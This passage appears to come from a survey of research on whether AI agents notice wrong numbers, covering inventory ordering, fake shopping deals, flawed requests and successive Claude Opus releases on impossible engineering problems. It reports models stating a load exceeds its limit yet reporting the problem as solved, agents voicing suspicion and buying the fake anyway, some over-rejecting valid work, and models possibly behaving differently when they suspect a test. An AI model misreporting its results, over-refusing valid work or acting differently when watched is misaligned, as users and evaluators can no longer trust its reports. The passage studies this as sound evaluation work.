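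A direct test would give the same agents correct risk scores from a second source, tell them to leave out any share that exceeds the client's limit, and measure the penalised score again. Another group would get only a warning that the data might be wrong. If the second source helped and the warning didn't, the researchers' recommendation would have much stronger support.

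## Agents that order stock and buy goods

The investment agents had little correct data to check the false risk scores against, but an agent that orders stock can often compare a recommended quantity with the shop's own record of sales and deliveries. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In their main set-up, a standard algorithm recommends an order in every period, and a language model can accept or change it.

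The algorithm resembles the calculation behind the 480-unit order. It multiplies average past demand by the expected delivery time plus one period, then adds a safety margin to get a target for total stock. It subtracts the stock on hand and all orders still on their way from this target, and recommends ordering the difference, up to a cap. If a shipment gets lost, the algorithm still counts it as on its way and so recommends ordering too little.

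The researchers' benchmark, InventoryBench, has 1,320 simulated ordering problems of about 50 periods each. In 720 of them the demand is invented, with patterns such as steady sales, a sudden jump or a seasonal cycle. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Delivery is immediate in a third of the problems and takes four periods in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to arrive after one period, two periods, three periods or never.

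The score is the shop's profit as a share of what it would earn by meeting all demand without holding leftover stock. These are the averages for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Who sets the order | All problems | Orders can get lost | Steady demand, reliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.445 | 0.154 | 0.802 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.385 | 0.771 |
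| Model forecasts, algorithm decides | 0.501 | 0.218 | 0.780 |

Letting Gemini change the algorithm's recommendation raised the average score by 21%. Where orders could get lost, the score was two and a half times as high. Grok 4.1 Fast also did best when it could change the recommendation. GPT-5 Mini scored about the same with the recommendation (0.461) as without it (0.460), and the researchers suspect it tended to ignore the algorithm.

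### A recommendation to order nothing

In one problem, about an H&M strap top, the algorithm recommended ordering 0 units in period 10 because it counted 936 units as in transit. Gemini noticed that three shipments at least four periods old had never arrived. It calculated that at most 390 units could still arrive, less than two periods' demand at about 230 units per period. It estimated a shortfall of about 300 units and ordered 210. The published excerpt of its reasoning doesn't explain why it ordered less than the shortfall.

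If the reference value is 390, the algorithm's figure was 140% too high. But 390 may itself have been too high, because any recent order also had at least a one-in-four chance of being lost.

The researchers made some shipments disappear at random, and the algorithm couldn't remove them, so the wrong total of 936 arose in the simulation without anyone planting it. The case shows that a model can catch this kind of error, but the study has no detection rate.

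The prompt also helped by telling Gemini that the algorithm couldn't detect lost orders, and that Gemini should look for overdue shipments and override the recommendation if it found any. Gemini still sometimes missed them. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before setting the final order. In one of the three problems, a quarter of orders never arrived. The model didn't always notice, and participants ordered more than it recommended.

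### Changes that make a good order worse

Baek and colleagues also describe a case where Gemini mistook random variation for a permanent rise in demand. Demand varied randomly around 100 units per period, with a standard deviation of 25. After two periods at 122 and 121, it reached 145, a level that should occur by chance about twice in 50 periods. Gemini then forecast 145 to 150 units for the next period. Demand in the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

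An agent that readily overrides the algorithm can therefore improve some orders and worsen others. In the table above, Gemini's changes lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.771 where demand was steady and delivery reliable. A test made up only of lost shipments would miss this drop, just as a test without clean cases misses false alarms.

Profit is also an imperfect sign of whether the model noticed the lost shipments. If a model simply orders more than the algorithm does, the extra stock will make up for lost shipments it never noticed. This raises profit where leftover stock is cheap to keep, but not where it is expensive. Gemini's results on the H&M problems with lost orders fit this pattern.

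| Profit per sale compared with the cost of keeping one unit for one period | Algorithm alone | Gemini decides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.152 | 0.070 |
| 4 times as high | 0.222 | 0.385 |
| 19 times as high | 0.250 | 0.578 |

Across all the problems where the two amounts were equal, Gemini had stock left over in 67% of periods and the algorithm in 47%. But extra ordering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemini's changes usually raised profit in the problems with invented demand and lost orders, even when leftover stock was expensive.

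The benchmark could fairly easily become a proper detection test, because each problem fixes demand and delivery in advance. An evaluator could run a problem once with lost shipments and once with every shipment arriving, then count how often the model writes off missing stock in each run. The size of each change is also worth recording. Baek and colleagues cite a study of four supply-chain companies in which people's small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts tended to reduce accuracy, while larger ones tended to improve it.

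### A $6 candle

Slobodan Manic, who writes for the website No Hacks, tested shopping agents with a fake offer in November 2026 and described the results in Search Engine Journal. Nine models made 6,156 simulated shopping trips for six kinds of Christmas present. On each trip the agent could search the listings, ask the user a question, and buy. In 3,240 of the trips, one of the ten listings was fake. It had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a fifth to a quarter of the normal price. The fake candle, for example, cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40.

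The agents bought the fake in 37% of the trips that offered it. The rates for individual models were as follows.

| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus: 0% | Claude Sonnet: 57% | Claude Haiku: 60% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol: 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra: 48% | GPT-6 Luna: 39% |

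A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), identifies the Opus and Haiku models as version 5.5. Manic doesn't know why Opus never bought the fake, but guesses that Anthropic trained it to look for such offers.

An agent choosing at random among ten listings would pick the fake 10% of the time, so Opus's record of 0 in 360 is good evidence that it avoided the fake. The other models' results are harder to interpret because an agent that buys a different candle may have distrusted the $6 one or just preferred the other. The 63% of trips without a fake purchase is therefore not a detection rate.

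Agents bought the fake in 65% of trips when it was listed first and in 34% when it was listed anywhere else. The wording of the request mattered about as much as the order of the listings. Agents bought the fake in 19% of trips when the user stated no preference, 40% when the user asked for the very best present, and 53% when the user asked for the best value.

In 315 trips, an agent wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of these (43%) it bought the fake anyway. Before buying a fake air fryer, Claude Sonnet remarked that the price could be a trap, but that nothing in the data pointed to one. This rate was no lower than the 37% of all trips in which agents bought the fake, although the comparison is loose because some models don't show their reasoning. The agents could have asked the user without penalty, but across the 315 trips they asked ten questions, all about slipper size.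 As with the investment agents, noticing something odd did not reliably lead to a better decision.

Manic ran the experiment alone, using fictional shops, and it has not been peer reviewed. He tested the models without the shopping apps that companies build around them, and those apps may have their own safeguards. He has published every request and answer, so others can check his counts. The experiment covered only six products, and the rates might be quite different for other goods.

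It is also unclear how much the low price contributed to agents buying the fake, because the fake also had the best rating and far more reviews. When Manic removed it, the agents bought the listing with a 4.9-star rating 78% of the time and one with a genuinely lower price only 16%. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating similarly raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models. The price probably still mattered, since agents bought the fake most often when the user asked for good value.

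### Why a very low price tests suspicion

A listing at a quarter of the normal price mainly tests whether an agent infers that such a low price probably means a fraud, a faulty product or a typing mistake. An agent that buys the $6 candle as the best value has compared the prices correctly but failed to make that inference. In the ordering example, a larger error only made the quantity less plausible, but a larger discount makes an offer both more suspicious and more attractive.

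The S-shaped detection curve may not describe purchases well. A candle at $22 instead of $24 is a slightly better offer, so an agent has good reason to buy it. As the price falls further, purchases should increase at first, then decrease once the agent becomes suspicious. Manic's fakes are all at one end of this range. To find where suspicion begins, an evaluator would need to test many discounts, perhaps from 5% to 90%, while keeping the rating and number of reviews the same.

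It would also help to know how often a model would buy at each price if no price made it suspicious. *PriceBench* (2026) uses the bookings that 28 models make to estimate how strongly they respond to price. An evaluator could make a similar estimate from ordinary prices, then look for the discount at which purchases fall below the level it predicts.

The test also needs cases with no error, such as a candle that costs $6 because the shop is closing down. Without them, an agent that refused every large discount would match Opus's perfect score.

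### When checking costs money

Agents often have to look up another detail to judge whether an offer is good, which may take time or money. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied how a cost for looking things up affects what agents buy. Market Business News describes their working paper, which they revised in October 2026 and has not been peer-reviewed.

In one experiment, eight models chose between coffee products in a simulated shop where they had to request each detail separately. Suppose one pack costs $9 for 250 grams and another costs $12 for 400 grams. An agent that never requests the weights can't tell that the second pack is cheaper per kilogram, at $30 rather than $36.

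Wadi and Ma varied the goal and the cost of each request. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agents chose the product with the lowest unit price.

| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and there was a cost, the models often didn't request the weight or the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. When the researchers put the whole price in one field, models could still leave out the weight. The same cost reduced correct choices by 11 points with the specific goal, compared with 60 with the vague one, so the models could find the right product despite the cost.

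An agent may be right to make fewer checks. According to *Paying to Know* (2026), a paper on markets for product information, an agent should stop buying information when the next piece is worth less than its price. Few shoppers would pay $10 to save $2 on coffee. The agent also can't tell from a vague goal whether the user cares about unit price.

Whether a shop should pay to have its stock orders checked depends partly on how much a wrong order costs. Suppose one order in 100 is wrong, and a check that always catches the mistake costs $10 per order. If a wrong order costs the shop $2,000 on average, the check saves an average of $20 per order and is worth paying for. If a wrong order costs only $500, the check saves $5 per order, which is less than its price.

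The coffee experiment didn't measure error detection directly, because all the information the agents saw was true. But an agent can't catch an error in a detail it never looks up. If lookups are free in a test but expensive in real use, the agent may catch more errors in the test than it would in real use. An evaluator should charge the agent a realistic price for each lookup, or at least state that lookups were free.

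### Requests with a false premise

Sometimes the user's own request is flawed. For example, a user might ask for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't give type sizes. An assistant that misses the problem will recommend a book anyway and invent the size. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for films, news, local businesses, sports products and books.

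The flaws fall into four groups. A request may leave out necessary information, contradict itself or the data, depend on something the data can't confirm, or ask for something outside the assistant's functional, legal or safety limits. Only some of these flaws involve quantities, so the results show how readily models question a request in general, not how well they check numbers.

For each pair of requests, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a clean request that the assistant could fulfil from the data, then introduced a single flaw while keeping the wording as close as possible to the clean version. The other model reviewed the result. Review and the removal of duplicates reduced the number of samples from 6,250 to 4,623.

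On average, the models pointed out the flaw in 51.5% of the requests. Two older Llama models scored 19.1% and 22.7%, which lowered the average. The other nine ranged from 53.8% to 60.0%, so the best one missed 40% of the flaws. Models did worst on requests that left out necessary information. Longer reasoning helped up to a point, but very long reasoning was associated with poorer critiques.

After pointing out a flaw, most models identified its cause and responded sensibly, for example by correcting the request or asking for clarification. GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 out of 1 for identifying causes and 0.83 for its responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing the flaw.

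This seems to conflict with the shopping experiment, where agents often expressed a doubt and then bought the fake. Part of the difference comes from how Chen and colleagues score detection. They count a flaw as detected only if the model's final answer points it out to the user, so a flaw that the model notices while reasoning and then ignores counts as missed. The high scores for responses therefore cover only cases where the model had already told the user about the problem.

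Three language models scored the answers. Two graduate students checked 500 of the answers and agreed with the combined scores 82.6% of the time, so a difference of about a point between the leading models is weak evidence that one is better.

The main results also don't include a false-alarm rate, although the clean requests would be ideal for measuring one. A model that scores 60% may therefore be better at spotting flaws than one that scores 54%, or it may just object more often, whether or not there is a flaw.

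## What a change between model releases can and cannot show

Suppose the shop's agent catches 8 of 20 wrong orders, then catches 16 after the developer releases a new version of the model. The new model may check numbers better, but the score could also have risen because the model reports its doubts differently, or because the evaluator changed something between the two tests.

A sound comparison gives both releases the same items, prompt, harness and reasoning effort, and scores them by the same rule. It includes clean cases to show whether the new release just flags more of everything, and several error sizes, because a single size can hide or exaggerate a gain. It also runs the old release again alongside the new one, since the old release may no longer get the same score.

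Giving both releases the same items lets a small test detect smaller differences. The evaluator can set aside the items that both releases caught or both missed and compare them on the rest. If the releases were equally good, each remaining item would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus this way on 21 impossible mechanics problems. Opus 5 rejected 15 problems that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 accepted. Sixteen coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven only about once in 2,000 tries. Five tosses would all land the same way one time in 16, so a test with 20 items can hardly establish an improvement of fewer than six items.

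### Three versions of Opus

In their later study, Yang and Wang tested three successive versions of Opus on problems about steel beams and spinning disks at set distances from their physical limits. If the stated load is beyond the point of collapse, one of the quantities the problem asks for has no valid value, and the model should answer "cannot solve".

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
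| Impossible beams rejected | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Impossible disks rejected | 5 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Valid beams solved | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Limits calculated precisely enough, in separate questions | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False alarms on valid beams and disks | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| Median length of a reply, including reasoning | 56,000 tokens | 30,400 tokens | 8,800 tokens |

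All three versions of Opus could calculate the load limit, although the first row alone suggests that Opus could hardly recognise an overloaded beam until version 5.5. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had a median error of at most 0.014%, yet they accepted loads that were 10% or 30% too high. In 27 replies, one of these two versions stated that the load or speed was over the limit, or gave a limit below that load or speed, but still accepted the impossible design and reported the problem as solved.

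Yang and Wang also gave Opus 5 new designs and asked only whether the stated load or speed was possible. It rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 valid ones. When they asked for full answers on the same 40 impossible designs, it accepted 21. So Opus 5 could recognize impossible loads and speeds, although its score of 1 in 20 seemed to show that it couldn't.

The rise from 1 to 20 is therefore good evidence of a change in what the model reports under one prompt. That change matters in practice because software that reads only the word "solved" would have accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams with Opus 5 and none with Opus 5.5. The rise isn't evidence that the model's ability to recognise an impossible beam improved by a similar amount. That ability may have improved somewhat, but Yang and Wang put the yes-or-no question only to Opus 5.

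The same reasoning-effort setting can evidently mean very different amounts of reasoning (see the last row of the table). Yang and Wang set it to "high" for every model, yet the typical reply from Opus 5.5 was less than a sixth as long as one from Opus 4.8. The two versions may count tokens differently, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. In this case at least, the better score didn't come from longer reasoning. Evaluators should publish the length of the replies as well as the setting.

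The earlier study by Yang and Wang, which covers five kinds of mechanics problem, puts the big improvement at a different release.

| Impossible problems rejected, of 30 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Retest about a day later | 9 | 12 | not tested |
| Retest with "flawed" as a possible answer | 30 | 30 | not tested |

In the first run, most of the gain came between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but it nearly disappeared in the retest. There, the two versions differed on only two of the 21 problems in the main comparison. Opus 5 did better on both, but two differences would favour the same version half the time by chance. When the researchers let the models answer "flawed" and asked them to name the defect, both versions rejected everything.

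Opus 5 may still be better than Opus 4.8 at noticing flaws. In the first run, Opus 5 mentioned the flaw in all 7 replies that failed to reject it, while Opus 4.8 mentioned it in only 8 of 23. Opus 4.8's perfect score with the "flawed" option doesn't rule this out, because the option may have prompted it to check more carefully.

### Other tests repeated on newer models

MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, regularly tests new models. One of its tests, BrokenArXiv, is similar to a test of wrong quantities but uses false theorems. The researchers change a result from the abstract of a new mathematics paper so that it contradicts the original, then ask the model to prove it. The model gets full credit for pointing out that the statement is false or admitting that it can't prove it, and half credit for proving a corrected version without mentioning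 the correction.

According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 37.7% on this test and GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%. The test had 87 statements and each model answered several times, so the 34-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this is only one comparison between two releases. The paper also reports a score of 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but includes no later version of Opus to compare it with.

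This gain is ambiguous in the same way as the one in Opus. On MathArena's set of research questions with definite answers, GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.1%, a rise of only 7 points. Solving problems and recognising a false theorem are different skills, but the difference between the two gains suggests that GPT-5.5 mainly became more willing to question the request.

In an experiment with 56 statements from March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results depended heavily on the request. It scored 13.8% when asked for a proof, but when asked to decide whether each statement was true or false, it recognised 60.7% of the false ones. It also wrongly called 18.7% of the original, true statements false. The ordinary BrokenArXiv score doesn't include true statements, so a model that declined to prove anything would get 100%. GPT-5.5 doesn't decline every proof, since it scored 98% on the proofs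 in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but a smaller gain in the BrokenArXiv score could come from more frequent refusals.

Newer models don't do better on every test of this kind. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer models on the same problems and checks, among other things, for references to papers that don't exist. The newer models produced 5.0 times as many fake references per answer, but they also cited sources 5.6 times as often, so the share of their references that were fake fell slightly. Whether the newer models got worse depends on whether a user cares about the number of fake references in an answer or the chance that any given reference is fake.

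No long series of this kind seems to exist for wrong quantities. Three versions of Opus, tested with two kinds of design, are too few to establish a trend, especially since an earlier test of the same versions gave a different pattern.

### Newer, larger and more expensive

The model pairs in *ResearchMath-14K* also differ in size. One pair is a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion. If the Qwen3.5 model does better, the reason could be its larger size or the newer release.

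A model's size alone can considerably affect how often it adopts wrong results, even within one generation. Yang and colleagues altered the results of calculations by a factor of up to 2 and reversed the sign in half the cases. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4% of the wrong results, and the larger GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters adopted 52.2%, and the one with 235 billion adopted 37.9%. But the larger model isn't always better. OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters adopted 58.0%, slightly more than the 54.6% adopted by the one with 20 billion.

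Extended reasoning had an even greater effect on the larger Qwen3 model. The version that reasons at length before answering adopted 19.2% of the wrong results, about half as many as the ordinary version. A team that switches from an old model without extended reasoning to a new one with it may credit the new generation with a gain that extended reasoning could also have given the old model.

Comparisons between releases can also mix the effects of price tier and generation. In the beam test, Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheapest tier, rejected 7 of 20 impossible beams. That was more than Opus 5, an older model from a more expensive tier, but far fewer than Opus 5.5. To measure the effect of a new generation, an evaluator should compare Haiku with Haiku and Opus with Opus. A shop choosing a model to buy can compare models across tiers, but it shouldn't treat the difference between Haiku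 and Opus as progress over time.

### Scores of zero and 100%

Yang and Wang tested Opus 5.5 on 32 more impossible designs, as close as 0.01% to the limit. It rejected all of them, as well as the 38 in the table, so its detection threshold is at or below 0.01%, and a later release can't do better on the same test. Opus 4.8 accepted all 20 impossible beams, including those 30% over the limit, so its threshold for beams under this prompt is above 30%, if it has one. The threshold therefore fell by a factor of at least 3,000, but the test can't show how much larger the true factor is.

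A score near the maximum can also hide a real change, because it has little room to rise. GPT-6-Sol rejected 36 of the 38 impossible designs in the main set, and its successor, GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 38. The number of valid problems they solved rose from 30 to 38 of 38, a clear improvement that the rejection scores alone would not show.

Even a perfect score leaves room for misses. If a model misses a share m of errors, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no misses in 20 trials is (1 − m)^20. With m = 14%, that chance is about 5%. So after 20 trials without a miss, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 14%. The general formula for this upper bound is

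m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of trials.

| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 38 | 7.6% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. The bound also applies to low scores. Opus 4.8 scored 0 in 20, which is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 14%, and Opus 5 scored 1 in 20, which is compatible with a rate of up to 22%. The beam test therefore provides no evidence of a difference between the two.

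These bounds apply only to errors like the ones in the test. Seventy designs of two kinds give little information about a third kind, because misses tend to cluster in particular situations. In the earlier study by Yang and Wang, three recent models together missed 12 impossible problems, and 8 of the 12 involved a beam on a bed that can push on it but not pull. Similarly, a shop that tests its agent with 70 orders that each have an extra zero learns very little about whether the agent would notice an order in the wrong unit.

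### More flags of every kind

A new release may catch more errors because it objects more often in general. This didn't happen with Opus, which raised no false alarms in any of the three versions. In the beam and disk test, however, GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, as many as GPT-6-Sol, but also rejected 18 of the 38 valid designs and solved only 2 of the 20 valid beams. Without valid designs in the test, the two models would have scored the same on beams.

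A change in incentives can have a similar effect. Yang and Wang told some models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "cannot solve" would score zero. Under this rule, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 5, with no false alarms. Haiku 5.5 also became more cautious, but it rejected 16 of the 20 valid beams. A developer who trains a new release to avoid wrong answers could get either result. An index such as d′ helps to tell them apart if the evaluator has measured both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

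### When an old model's score changes

Most evaluators reach a commercial model through its developer's servers. The developer can change how it runs the model without changing the name, and an outsider often can't tell. Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks in one run and 13 of them nine days later, with the same ordinary prompt. On the 20 impossible beams, it rejected 1, 3 and 0 in successive runs.

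Differences this small could easily be chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. The change in the earlier study is harder to attribute to chance. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but it rejected 12 in the retest that began about a day later. Yang and Wang used the same prompts and the same program to reach the model, and the service reported the same model name. In the retest, Opus 5 solved almost as many valid problems as before, while Opus 4.8's score changed by only two problems and Sonnet 5.5's by one. The researchers couldn't determine whether Anthropic had changed something or Opus 5 varies more than the first three runs had shown.

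The rejection score of Opus 5 fell by at least 11 problems without a new release. Whatever the cause, that is large compared with the original gap of 16 problems between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An evaluator who tests the new release this month and takes the old release's score from last year could mistake such a change for progress or decline. It is safer to run both releases several times in the same period, alternating between them. If the developer has withdrawn the old release, this is impossible and the comparison has to stay tentative.

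### Items that favour the newer model

An easy way to find difficult test items is to keep the ones that a current model gets wrong, but this makes the next model look better than it is. Suppose that two releases are equally good, and each catches any given error with a probability of 70%. The evaluator tests the older release on 100 errors and keeps the 30 that it misses. The newer release then catches about 21 of these 30. The detection rate appears to rise from 0% to 70%, but the older release would also catch about 21 if it were run again.

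Yang and Wang chose their five kinds of problem partly because Sonnet 5 did badly on practice examples. They then generated new problems for the test, which removes the effect of chance misses, but the choice of kinds still puts Sonnet 5 at a disadvantage. In the first run, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 of 30 impossible problems and Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28. This gap held up better in the retest than the one between the two Opus versions. Of the 10 impossible problems that the researchers could compare in the retest, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 9 that Sonnet 5 failed to reject, and the reverse never happened. So the improvement is probably real for these kinds of problem, but it might well be smaller on a set chosen without reference to Sonnet 5.

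MathArena's Apex test consists of 12 problems that four leading models of August 2025 each failed in all four attempts, so those models score zero by design. Choosing problems that models fail also picks out faulty ones. A late draft had 24 problems, and the researchers found faults in half of them. Without that check, newer models would have lost points for not solving unanswerable problems. In a test of whether agents notice wrong quantities, this kind of selection would collect cases where the evaluator's script failed to plant the error.

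Published test items may also end up in the training data of later models. A model could then recognise the order for 4,800 units as the wrong one from a well-known test, without comparing it to the sales records. MathArena reduces this risk by creating a new set of false theorems each month from the previous month's papers. But releases tested in June and September then get different sets of theorems, unless someone reruns the older release on the new set.

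Numerical tests have an easier solution, because a program can generate fresh numbers for the same kind of problem. Yang and Wang have withheld 76 designs that no model has been given. If a later release does much better on the published designs than on these, it has probably learned the published ones. Yang and Wang also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into the released files. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the files. Neither measure would reveal that a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar beam problems. The model would then do equally well on the withheld designs without necessarily having become better at checking orders or doses.

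Models may also recognise that they are being tested, even on items they have never seen. A neat problem with one implausible figure looks like an exam question. A model that suspects a test may behave as if the prompt had warned it about errors, and such warnings have a large effect. When Yang and Wang told models to check nine impossible problems for flaws and offered "flawed" as an answer, every model that had previously missed a flaw rejected more of the problems, and five models also raised more false alarms. There is little direct evidence that suspicion of being tested has inflated scores on wrong quantities. An evaluator could check for this effect by placing the same errors in neat test problems and in ordinary working files, then seeing whether the newer release improves more on the test problems.

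### Tools and time limits

A limit that didn't affect the old model may lower the new model's score. In September 2025, MathArena allowed models 20 tool calls for each problem from Project Euler, a series of mathematical programming puzzles. That was more than enough for the models of the time. A few months later, newer open-weight models often came close to the limit. When MathArena raised it to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The original comparison was fair in the sense that every model had the same limit, but it partly measured how few tool calls a model needed.

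*Beyond Benchmarks* also reports faults that affected only one model or model family. The instruction "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and Claude Opus 4.6 often ran out of space for its answer until the researchers switched on an outdated setting. Early services running OpenAI's open-weight models ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium level. Because using the same settings doesn't guarantee that models are tested under the same conditions, MathArena first tries to reproduce the developer's published scores and investigates if it can't.

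Time limits matter most for models that reason for a long time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected only 3 of the 20 impossible beams, but it accepted only 2 and returned no answer for the other 15, in ten cases because it reached the 45-minute limit. If it had finished every problem, its score could have been anywhere between 3 and 18. Yang and Wang report the missing answers separately. If they had reported only a detection rate, Gemini 4 Argon would have appeared to accept impossible beams about as readily as Opus 5.

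### How the choice of success level affects a trend

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents has the same difficulties. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so a trend is meaningful only if all its points come from the same version of the calculation.

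A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It is a threshold, like the error size that a model catches half the time, and the 50% level is a convention in both cases. An agent that fails half its tasks is of limited use, and requiring 80% success gives a shorter horizon.

Requiring a higher detection rate can change which model is better. With the simple detection curve, a model with a threshold of 3% and a steepness of 4 catches errors 90% of the time only once they reach about 10.6%. A model with a threshold of 4% and a steepness of 8 does so from about 7.5%. The first model is better at the 50% level, but the second is better at the 90% level. A pharmacy would care more about the 90% level, so an evaluator should publish the whole curve, or at least two points on it.

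METR's measure also fails when its tasks are too easy for the models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and stated that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A detection threshold reported as "at or below 0.01%" has the same limitation. Until the evaluator adds harder tasks or smaller errors, the trend line stops, though the models may continue to improve.

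### What a lower threshold means at work

If a new release has a lower threshold when measured under identical conditions, the number of additional mistakes it will catch depends on how large the mistakes are in practice. For example, the two invented models with thresholds of 10% and 3% might both check orders at two shops that each have 100 wrong orders.

| Wrong orders in the shop | Older model catches | Newer model catches |
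|---|---|---|
| 70 tenfold errors, 20 errors of 50%, 10 errors of 5% | 91 | 97 |
| 10 tenfold errors, 20 errors of 50%, 70 errors of 5% | 45 | 79 |

The same improvement catches 6 more wrong orders in the first shop and 34 more in the second. But errors of 5% may not matter much to the second shop, and the first would gain more from preventing the typing mistakes. Wrong orders are also rare, so if the new release raises false alarms even slightly more often, the extra false alarms may outnumber the extra catches.

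Real errors are also more varied than planted ones. An order may have the right quantity but the wrong product, or a figure may be correct but a month old. A gain with one kind of quantity may not carry over to another. Even within the engineering test, Opus 5 rejected half of the impossible disks but almost none of the impossible beams, although it calculated the limits of both precisely.

The most serious gap between tests and real work may be that a model can miss errors it would make itself. A script that alters numbers at random is not especially likely to produce those errors, but in real work the same model, or one like it, may have produced the figure. In Yang and Wang's test, one of the beams' supports joins a weaker and a stronger section, and the calculation has to use the weaker one. In 21 of the accepted replies, the model used the stronger section instead, which made most of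 the impossible loads look possible. If an engineer had made the same mistake in a design, a model that made it too would have confirmed the result.

Asking a model to review its own work helps only partly. On BrokenArXiv, when models could criticise and revise their proofs up to twice, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1's rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models mostly tried to repair the proof instead of questioning the statement.

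Suppose a checking agent catches 90% of planted errors, but 40 of a shop's 100 real errors come from a misreading that the agent also makes. If it misses all 40 and catches 90% of the other 60, it will catch 54 real errors in total. A new release could catch more planted errors without catching more real ones. If the shop uses the same model to forecast sales and to check the orders, a new release could also change which errors occur. To compare the releases on real errors, an evaluator would have to collect mistakes that the forecasting agent actually made, have a person establish the right values, and give both the old and the new release those orders to check.
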